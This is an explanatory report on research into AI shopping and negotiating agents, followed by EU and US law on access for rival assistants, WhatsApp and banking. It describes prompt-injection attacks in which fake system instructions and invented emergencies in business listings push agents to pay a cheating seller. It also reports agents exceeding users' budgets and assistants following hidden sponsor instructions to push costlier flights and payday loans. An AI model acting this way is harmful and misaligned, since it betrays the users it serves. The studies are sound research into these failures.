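In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight categories of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines. They copied eight products per category from Amazon and showed them in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot of the page and instructions to find, for example, a good stapler for someone with no particular requirements. It then explained its reasoning and put one product in the basket.

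Sales figures from a real shop can't show how much a product's position on the page matters, because shops tend to put their best sellers at the top. The researchers therefore made 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products in every version, so a good stapler was as likely to land in the bottom row as a poor one. They also randomly changed each price, rating and number of reviews, and gave random products labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". If an agent picks from the top row more often over thousands of these pages, position must be the reason.

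Since everything changes at once, the researchers separated the effects with a conditional logit, a statistical model that scores each product by adding up contributions from its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and remaining qualities. The chance that the agent picks a product is its e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all eight products. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If a product has a 10% chance of being picked, its odds are 1 to 9, and the label raises them to 2.9 to 9, a 24% chance.

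The model also converts each effect into an equivalent price change, shown in the table. A positive figure is how much a seller could raise the price after the change without losing sales, and a negative figure is the price cut needed to make up for the change.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
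| Gains the "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

By these figures, Sonnet 4 would find a €115 pair of shoes in the top row as attractive as the same pair at €54 in the bottom row. The exact size of this price gap is doubtful, because most of the random price changes were smaller than a third and a doubling is an extrapolation from them. But the effect of position is large. Given eight identical products, Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and each of the two in the middle of the top row about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 instead preferred the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the right-hand half of the page.

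All three agents slightly penalized sponsored products. Advertisers may still gain overall, since paying for a sponsored listing usually puts a product near the top. The agents gave much more weight to the "Overall Pick" label, although the shop awards it and can give it to any product it wants to sell.

Position and labels still mattered when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data, much like what a shop's API would send, so the look of the page does not explain these preferences. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference with Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but also telling them to put price first worked much better. With Sonnet 4, a 10% price cut then raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81%, compared with about 20% before. The "Overall Pick" label lost much of its influence, though some preference for position remained. A user who asks for "the cheapest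 pair with at least 4.5 stars" is therefore better protected than one who asks for "a good pair".

Allouah and colleagues also tested pages where one product was clearly the best choice, such as eight products that were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 9% of the time and Sonnet 4 almost never failed. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Some agents identified the better option but rejected it. The reasons they gave were that the lower price might be a display error or that they preferred the "standard" price.

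The experiment measures which products agents prefer by default, not how well they complete a whole shopping task. The agents could not open product pages and knew nothing about the user, and the researchers left out reasoning models. They also didn't test people on the same pages, and people also favour products at the top of a page. Amazon told the court that Comet might miss the best price. These results make that plausible for agents of the time, but they don't show that Comet's users would have done better without it.

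Other tests suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. For models that responded to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models that largely ignored price. When the agents saw pictures, they picked the first product almost every time. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which tested agents in a realistic web shop, also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges changed their choices substantially.

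### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers can adapt their listings to these preferences. Allouah and colleagues ran each buying agent on 200 shuffles of the original listings in each category. They then picked one product at random, showed GPT-4.1 its page and the sales figures, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing any features. They repeated the same shuffles with the new title and compared sales.

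The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the title rewrites made no significant difference, but a few had large effects. One mouse mat gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer after its new title put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. With the same title, it gained 5.3 points with Sonnet 4 and saw no significant change with Gemini. The mat itself was unchanged, so many of GPT-4.1's users would have received a different product only because a title was reworded. Only one seller per category rewrote its title, and the gains might shrink if every seller did.

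A model update can move sales just as much. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row, and a Kenmore washing machine's share fell by about 26 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues emphasise that agents often choose a few products and ignore others completely, but that these preferences are unstable. A seller could lose most of its agent customers overnight, and users would get a different "best" product for the same request.

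### Microsoft's market of agents

In the mock shop, only the buyer had an agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested what happens when businesses have agents too. The researchers, nearly all from Microsoft, invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one.

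The score for each purchase is what the order is worth to the customer minus the price. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the food, and any other order is worth nothing. If the food costs $20 on average, an agent that buys the right order for $18 scores $22. If the customer required live music, an agent that pays $15 at a restaurant without it scores minus $15.

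When the search returned three well-matched businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Scores were lower with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than a rule that always bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Agents can ask about the seating and the music, which that rule ignores.

Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, the total score in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

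Every model strongly favoured the first of the three offers it received and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, but even in its best case it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some tests. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, and waiting has drawbacks too, but the user loses out when a better offer arrives a moment later. The preference also rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for charging less. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it explains part of the trouble with longer lists as well, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get a bad offer first.

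Position in the search results mattered much less in Microsoft's market. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever their order. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 had strongly favoured the top left of the page. Agents in Microsoft's market could question each business before deciding, which may explain the difference.

### Manipulation and prompt injection

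Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection. In the basic version, the description appeared to end and was followed by a fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant. The stronger version described an emergency in which health inspectors had closed one competitor and the FBI was investigating the others for credit card fraud.

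Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, though the emergency message had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. After prompt injection, they often sent all of their payments to the cheating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or customers.

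The better models' results are encouraging, but the experiment used fixed attacks written in advance. A real attacker can try hundreds of versions against the same model and keep the one that works. Good results in this experiment are therefore no substitute for a spending limit that the agent can't change.

### Anthropic's office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The employees told Claude in short interviews in December 2025 what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without asking anyone for approval.

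Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only one of the Opus runs counted, and the employees didn't know which. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

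Models were assigned at random, so the company could compare the same person's results, and often the same item's price, under both. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Both estimates are statistically significant but have wide margins of error. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

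When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. The $5.55 difference is less reliable because the two groups of deals did not involve the same items.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they saw their purchases and sales from all four runs, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance. They may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. But an ordinary user would not even have these results to compare, because their agent would buy a bike only once.

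Giving the agents tougher instructions did not help. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves. Buyers who told their agents to "negotiate hard" paid no less than other buyers.

This was a small market among colleagues at an AI company, and nobody was trying to cheat. The agents also knew little about the people they represented. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

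### Bargaining for phones, cars and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps between models from several companies. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and used 50 in the main test. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

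To measure how much a weaker model costs its user, the researchers compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a smaller Qwen model replaced one of the copies. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the weaker models were already old or small in 2025. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's throughout the experiment, so a shopper who upgrades to a better agent may gain less than a shop that does the same.

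Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 12% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 2%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk is mainly to users with little money to spare. A payment check outside the agent, like the one in Google's AP2, would stop such purchases.

Such a check would not help users with generous budgets. Several buyer agents told the seller their budget, the seller then asked for more than the retail price, and the buyer agreed. Buyers with the largest budget also got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with the smallest budget. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with very little money can only close a deal at a low price. But the conversations suggest that agents also stopped bargaining once the price fell within the budget. A user who is prepared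 to pay €120 for shoes might do better to tell the agent the limit is €100 and raise it later.

### What a better negotiator is worth

Because of these gaps, how well an agent bargains depends partly on what its user can pay for a model. Opus 5.5 costs forty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, and subscribers pay more for plans that let them use strong models heavily. If a better agent costs an extra $20 a month, then at Anthropic's figure of $2.45 saved per purchase, the user has to buy at least nine things a month to save more than the extra cost.

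The result changes if savings grow with the price, as they probably do. The table assumes a saving of either 12%, as in the office market, or 2%, as for the weakest buyers Zhu and colleagues tested.

| Negotiated purchases per month | Net result at 12% | Net result at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8 loss | $18 loss |
| $1,000 | $100 gain | Breaks even |
| $5,000 | $580 gain | $80 gain |

A household that spends a lot can easily recover the cost of the better agent through discounts, while one that spends little may be right to keep the weaker agent and accept worse deals. Large retailers are in an even better position because they can spread the cost of an excellent selling agent over millions of sales.

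For now the problem is limited to things people haggle over, such as second-hand goods, cars, houses and building work, because a better negotiator saves nothing when the price is fixed. The advantage also depends on the other side having a weaker model. If every buyer and seller paid for Opus, they would all spend more without gaining an edge.

Most people would struggle to judge whether the extra $20 was worth it. The employees in Anthropic's market could not reliably tell which model had served them better, so users of a weak agent may see no reason to switch.

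### Assistants that work for a sponsor

The agents in the experiments above had instructions to help their users and sometimes did it badly. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the company that runs an assistant has a different goal. The model plays a booking assistant on a flight site, and its hidden instructions gently encourage it to favour three sponsoring airlines. When a user asks for a flight to Mumbai, the assistant can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's flight on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

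Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The differences show that companies can train models to resist such instructions better, but even at the lowest of these rates, a model would advise more than one user in four to pay about twice as much.

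*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Two of the newest, Qwen3.5-9B (81%) and Qwen3.6-35B (73%), had the highest rates. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the recommendation in each answer. When a different model classified the same answers, the average was 65% or 71%.

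The user's wealth affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations far more than the site's commission did. When the model was told that the user had $500, it recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials. When it was told the user had $200,000, it did so in around 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. As in the bargaining experiment, users were worse off when the agent was told they had money.

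In another test, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user said they were in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs.

Maier and colleagues also tested a defence that any user could try. They added a sentence to the request asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% with the open-weight models and to zero with the two OpenAI models. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, with a rate of 2.4% for the open-weight models. The paper's title credits the table, but the instruction about price probably accounted for most of the drop, as it had in the mock shop. Such a rule is harder to write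 for running shoes, where the cheapest pair may be a poor choice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how sponsored recommendations affected people choosing an e-book with an AI assistant or a search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two such experiments with 2,012 participants. Assistants that actively promoted sponsored books persuaded many more people to choose them than prominent placement in search results did. But those people were not significantly more willing to swap their book for $1, so the experiments don't show that they ended up with books they valued less.

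The company that runs an assistant normally writes the assistant's hidden instructions. OpenClaw's users can read and change their agent's instructions, but users of a hosted agent have to trust the company or check the agent's advice against another source.

### Whether newer models do better

The table compares earlier and later models on the weaknesses that these experiments measured.

| Weakness | Earlier models | Later models |
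|---|---|---|
| Misses a product that costs 1% less | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 64%; GPT-4o: 26% | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.5%; GPT-4.1: 9% |
| Misses a rating that is 0.1 higher | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 7%; GPT-4o: 72% | Claude Sonnet 4: 29%; GPT-4.1: 15% |
| Follows injected instructions | GPT-4o: often | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: rarely |
| Takes the first offer | GPT-4o: up to 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: up to 100% |
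| Recommends the sponsored flight | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 61%; GPT-4o: 45% | GPT-5.1: about 50%; Qwen3.6-35B: 73% |

Newer models were better at spotting a lower price and resisting crude attacks, but they did not steadily improve at waiting for a second offer or putting the user before a sponsor. The sponsor result makes sense because a more capable model can also follow a sponsor's instructions more accurately, and whether it favors the user or the sponsor depends on how its maker trained it.

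All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots. Astra is far more capable, so it would probably make few of the simple price errors. New tests are needed to find out whether it would favour a sponsor or accept the first offer, because the older results are a poor guide to that.

Agent makers can reduce some of these biases without a better model. A harness could show the products in two orders and check that the agent picks the same one both times, or delay payment until three sellers have replied. Each check uses more tokens and time, and a company that earns money from sponsors has little reason to add it.

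## WhatsApp's exclusion of rival assistants and the law on compelled access

A user whose agent bargains badly or favours a sponsor can switch to another only if the new one can work where the user needs it. In January 2026 Meta closed WhatsApp to every general-purpose AI assistant except its own, Meta AI. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU each ordered Meta to let rivals in. If an agent's maker used the same law against a shop that blocks buying agents, its case would usually be much weaker than the one against Meta.

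### The new terms and the services that left

Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to answer questions about a booking. AI companies used the API to offer assistants that people could add and message like any other contact.

On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section on "AI Providers" to the terms for the interface. The section, which Italy's competition authority quotes in its decision against Meta (AGCM, 2025), barred companies from using the interface to offer language models or general-purpose assistants where these were "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". A restaurant could therefore still use a language model to take orders. Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which services the ban covered. The ban applied immediately to newcomers, and from 15 January 2026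 to assistants already on WhatsApp.

Teresa Ribera, the European Commissioner in charge of competition, named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among those assistants in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot also left WhatsApp. Luzia, made by the Spanish company Factoria Elcano, had been on WhatsApp since April 2023, months before it had its own app. Poke, made by a Californian start-up, is a personal agent that connects to the user's email, calendar and files, and can reschedule a meeting or book a trip after a short exchange of messages.

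All of these services were also available elsewhere, so most users lost only a convenient way to reach them. Some also lost their chat history. ChatGPT users could keep old conversations by linking their phone number to a ChatGPT account, but Copilot users could only export a copy, because Microsoft had let them chat on WhatsApp without signing in. The ban did more damage to small companies, which relied on WhatsApp to find users.

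OpenClaw links to the user's personal WhatsApp account as an extra device, much as WhatsApp's desktop program does, and doesn't need the business interface. The ban therefore didn't cover it, but the authorities' orders don't protect it either.

### The cases in Italy, Brazil and the EU

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | Italy opens a case over Meta AI's place in WhatsApp |
| 25 November 2025 | Italy extends the case to the new terms |
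| 4 December 2025 | The European Commission opens its own case, covering the European Economic Area (EEA) except Italy |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy announces an order to suspend the terms |
| January 2026 | Brazil orders Meta to suspend them |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its first objections |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta offers rivals paid access in Europe |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee and takes over the Italian case |
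| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision |

The Italian case began with a complaint about the prominence of Meta's assistant in WhatsApp. In March 2025 Meta had built the assistant into the app, with an icon on the main screen and a place in the search bar, while users had to find rival assistants and add them as contacts. WhatsApp had 37 million users in Italy, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*, and all of them became potential users of Meta AI almost immediately.

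The new terms then removed the rivals altogether. In its press release, AGCM's *A576* (2025), the authority said this could limit market access and technical development, harming consumers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority thought the matter urgent because assistants were gaining users very fast. It considered the current chance to train models on what those users wrote "unrepeatable", so a company that missed it might never catch up.

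Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued an order in January after complaints from the makers of Luzia and of Zapia, another assistant. A federal court suspended the order later that month. CADE's tribunal upheld it in March, and Meta then offered paid access in Brazil too.

The European Commission's case was similar to Italy's. In *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), the Commission described WhatsApp as "an important entry point" for assistants to reach consumers and warned that the ban could permanently marginalise smaller competitors. Meta responded by replacing the ban with a fee. In *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

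Press reports put the fee at roughly €0.05 to €0.13 per message, depending on the country. At 20 replies a day, or 600 a month, one user would cost an assistant's maker €30 to €78 a month. That is more than the $20 many people pay for a month of ChatGPT, and a free assistant would have no income from the user. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". In May Meta also offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

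The June order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue of €152 billion, those limits would be about €15 billion and €21 million a day. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or June 2029 at the latest. It covers only the business interface, so Meta AI can keep its place in the search bar.

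Italy closed its own case the day before the Commission's order (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*), because the Commission had taken it over. Meta filed its appeal with the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but a court can suspend it. In 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them (Steptoe, *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*).

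### Dominance, refusal, urgency and justification

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, though holding one is legal. An authority that wants to force a dominant company to deal with a rival has to work through several steps.

**Dominance.** The Commission found that WhatsApp had probably dominated consumer messaging in the EEA since at least January 2023. People can quickly install another messaging app, but they can't make their contacts switch too. New messaging services therefore struggle to grow, and developers who want to offer an assistant through a messaging app have few comparable alternatives to WhatsApp.

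Even a dominant company can normally choose whom it deals with. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the rival had no objective justification, a combination that few companies can prove.

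The court relaxed this rule in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to allow an app from the energy company Enel on Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The app was for finding and booking car-charging points. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that access need not be indispensable when the dominant company developed the infrastructure for others to use as well. Meta built the Business API for others to use, and had already let AI companies use it. Steptoe notes that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it from the start.

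Lawyers disagree about how far the Android Auto judgment helps the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's blog treats it as nearly decisive against Meta. Under the Android Auto test, the Commission would have to show only that the exclusion could harm competition. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is "genuinely indispensable" to assistants. If Steptoe is right, Meta has a strong argument, because ChatGPT became the most popular assistant mainly through its own website and app.

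The urgency requirement applies only to interim measures, for which the Commission needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera argued that the market could "tip" towards one company before the investigation ended. That argument is more convincing for Luzia and Poke, which might run out of money while waiting for a judgment, than for ChatGPT, which was well ahead of Meta AI.

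Meta can still win if it had a justification that outweighs the harm. A spokesperson said that Meta's systems "were not designed to support" the strain from AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). The strain may have been real, since people send an assistant far more messages than they send an airline. But Meta could have limited the number of messages, and OpenAI had offered to help pay for the infrastructure. After Meta agreed to carry the same messages for a fee, it could hardly argue that its systems couldn't handle them.

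Meta also argued that the interface was for businesses to talk to their customers. AI companies are businesses too, and the people who message their assistants are customers, so this defence depends on a distinction that Meta drew only in October 2025. Meta's argument that assistants could reach users in other ways, such as through app stores and websites, is better, particularly when applied to the larger companies. The Commission rejected both this argument and the technical one, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

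After the order, Meta complained that "some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free while European firms paid for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is only partly fair. Under the old terms, Meta charged businesses mainly for messages they started, such as adverts and delivery notices, and let them answer customers for free. Assistants mostly send answers too, but they send so many that a modest fee based on Meta's costs would be much easier to defend than the one it chose.

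### Could an agent's maker use the same law against a shop?

Suppose the maker of the shoe-buying agent complains to the Commission that shops are blocking the agent. The table compares Amazon and an independent shoe shop with WhatsApp. It leaves out urgency, which matters only for interim measures, and adds harm to competition, which the Commission would have to show in its final decision.

| Step | WhatsApp | Amazon | Independent shoe shop |
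|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Likely across the EEA | Arguable in some countries | No, so the complaint fails here |
| Refusal | Withdrew access to an interface built for other companies | Blocks agents from pages built for shoppers | Same as Amazon |
| Harm to competition | Meta AI gains users at rivals' expense | Amazon's own shopping agents may gain | Little, as the shop has no agent to protect |
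| Justification | System load | Account security, fraud and mistaken orders | Not needed |

The need to prove dominance would rule out a complaint against most shops, probably including eBay, whose contract terms ban agents that buy without human review. A complaint against Amazon would have a better chance. In 2022 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in France, Germany and Spain as a marketplace for independent sellers. But sellers may depend on Amazon more than shoppers do, so the agent's maker would have to show that Amazon was dominant on the shoppers' side of the marketplace too.

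The next difficulty is the type of access. Amazon built its product pages for people and can argue that it never invited other companies' software to use them. If that argument succeeded, *Bronner* would apply, and the agent's maker would struggle to prove that Amazon is indispensable when the agent can buy the same shoes from dozens of retailers. The maker's best reply is that it can't credibly promise to find the best price if its agent can't check the largest shop.

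A dominant shop that adopted a checkout protocol would be more exposed to legal claims for access. If it opened an interface to ChatGPT and Gemini but refused a start-up's agent, its position would be closer to Google's in the Android Auto case. This gives dominant shops an awkward incentive never to open an interface to outside agents, because that is legally safer.

Amazon would also have better justifications than Meta. Poke can answer people on WhatsApp without accessing their WhatsApp accounts, whereas a buying agent enters a customer's account, uses a saved card and places an order that the shop has to fulfil. A shop can reasonably require such an agent to identify itself and prove that the customer approved the purchase. But its restrictions have to match the risk, so fraud would be a poor reason to exclude an agent that signs its requests and carries the customer's signed approval,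 especially if the shop's own agent did neither.

Even if the maker won, the Commission would have to work out new terms of access. Ribera could tell Meta to "go back to what they were doing", but Amazon has no earlier arrangement with most agents. Someone would have to decide how many pages an agent may open, who pays for a wrong order and whether the agent must show sponsored listings.

In the US, the maker's prospects are worse. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. Amazon had no such arrangement with Perplexity and told it to stay out before Comet was released.

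### Banks have to admit companies their customers choose

A competition case starts after a company has refused access, and the rival may go bankrupt before the case ends. EU payment law requires access in advance. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in 2018, a bank with online accounts must give any licensed company its customer chooses access to that customer's account, whether or not the bank is dominant. The company doesn't need a contract with the bank.

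There are two main kinds of licensed service. An account information service reads balances and transactions, and a payment initiation service tells the bank to make a payment. To pay for a €115 pair of shoes through the second kind, a user's agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent passes the shop's name and the price to a licensed payment company.
2. The payment company identifies itself to the user's bank with a digital certificate and submits the payment.
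3. The bank asks the user to approve it, normally with two forms of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval is valid only for that amount and that shop.
4. The bank sends the money.

The bank must not treat this payment worse than one the user made directly, unless it has an objective reason. It can block the payment company if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it must report the block to the regulator and normally has to tell the user. If someone made the payment without the user's permission, the bank generally has to refund the user first, and can then recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. Shoppers have no comparable protection when Amazon blocks their agents.

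An AI agent can't hold the licence because it is software, but its maker can. A company that wants to initiate payments needs insurance, security procedures, a regulator's approval and at least €50,000 in capital. A company that only reads accounts can register under lighter rules. Most makers would find it easier to work through a licensed payment company. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could also do this, if a licensed company would take them as a customer. Without such a company, they have no right to connect the agent to the bank's interface.

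The approval step limits how much an agent can do alone. Banks may skip the second proof for some payments of up to €30 and for payees the user has marked as trusted, but they don't have to. An agent that waits overnight for a price to fall may therefore still need its user to approve the payment. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on new payment rules that keep this basic system.

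### Section 1033 in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their own financial data in electronic form, but not a right to have another company make payments. The law defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person, and the scope of those words is now in dispute.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the law, issued a rule in October 2024 that would require banks to let authorised companies collect, free of charge, a customer's balances, up to two years of transactions and the details needed to make a payment from the account. Banks sued in Kentucky the day it was issued. They argued that Congress meant to give access to people with a duty to the customer, such as a trustee, and not to every company the customer signs up with.

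The CFPB turned against the rule in 2025 and began to reconsider it. It asked the public who should count as a representative and whether banks should be able to charge fees. JPMorgan Chase had already told data companies that it would charge them. It later agreed on prices with several, including Plaid, which connects many financial apps to banks. In October 2025 the Kentucky court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished its review.

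| | EU: PSD2 | US: the 2024 rule under section 1033 |
|---|---|---|
| What the third party can do | Read accounts and initiate payments | Read data, including details needed to pay |
| What it needs | A licence or registration, insurance and a certificate | No federal licence, but security standards and the customer's signed authorisation |
| How it may use the data | Only for the service the customer asked for | Only as reasonably necessary for that service; no targeted advertising |
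| How long permission lasts | Customers usually confirm access to account data every 180 days | Up to a year before the customer must renew |
| Fees for access | Banks can't make access depend on a paid contract | Banned by the rule, but now under review |
| Who could qualify | The agent's maker, or a licensed partner | The agent's maker, if the rule survives |

The banks' narrow reading would favour some agents over others. An agent advocate whose maker owed a legal duty only to the user could still claim to be a representative, while a platform agent that earned commission from shops would find that harder. A user who runs an agent at home could avoid the dispute by personally downloading the data and giving the agent the file, though the agent would then be working with old information.

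To make a right of access work in practice in banking, the EU had to decide who may connect, how they prove their identity, what the customer must approve and who pays when something goes wrong. Some advocates of independent agents want the same right for shopping agents, which would need more rules because shops sell far more varied products than banks do.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already imposes duties in advance on gatekeepers, very large companies whose services connect many businesses with consumers. The Commission normally presumes that a company qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

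WhatsApp is on the Commission's list, but the DMA did not help the excluded assistants. The DMA requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival messaging services, and Steptoe explains that this duty doesn't include admitting AI assistants to the business interface. The Commission therefore had to rely on Article 102.

AI agents can themselves fall under the DMA, which covers virtual assistants and defines them as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An agent that books flights fits that description well. But the Commission designated no virtual assistants in 2023 or 2024. If it designated one, its provider could no longer rank its own products above competitors', which would address one of the conflicts of interest that users have trouble detecting.

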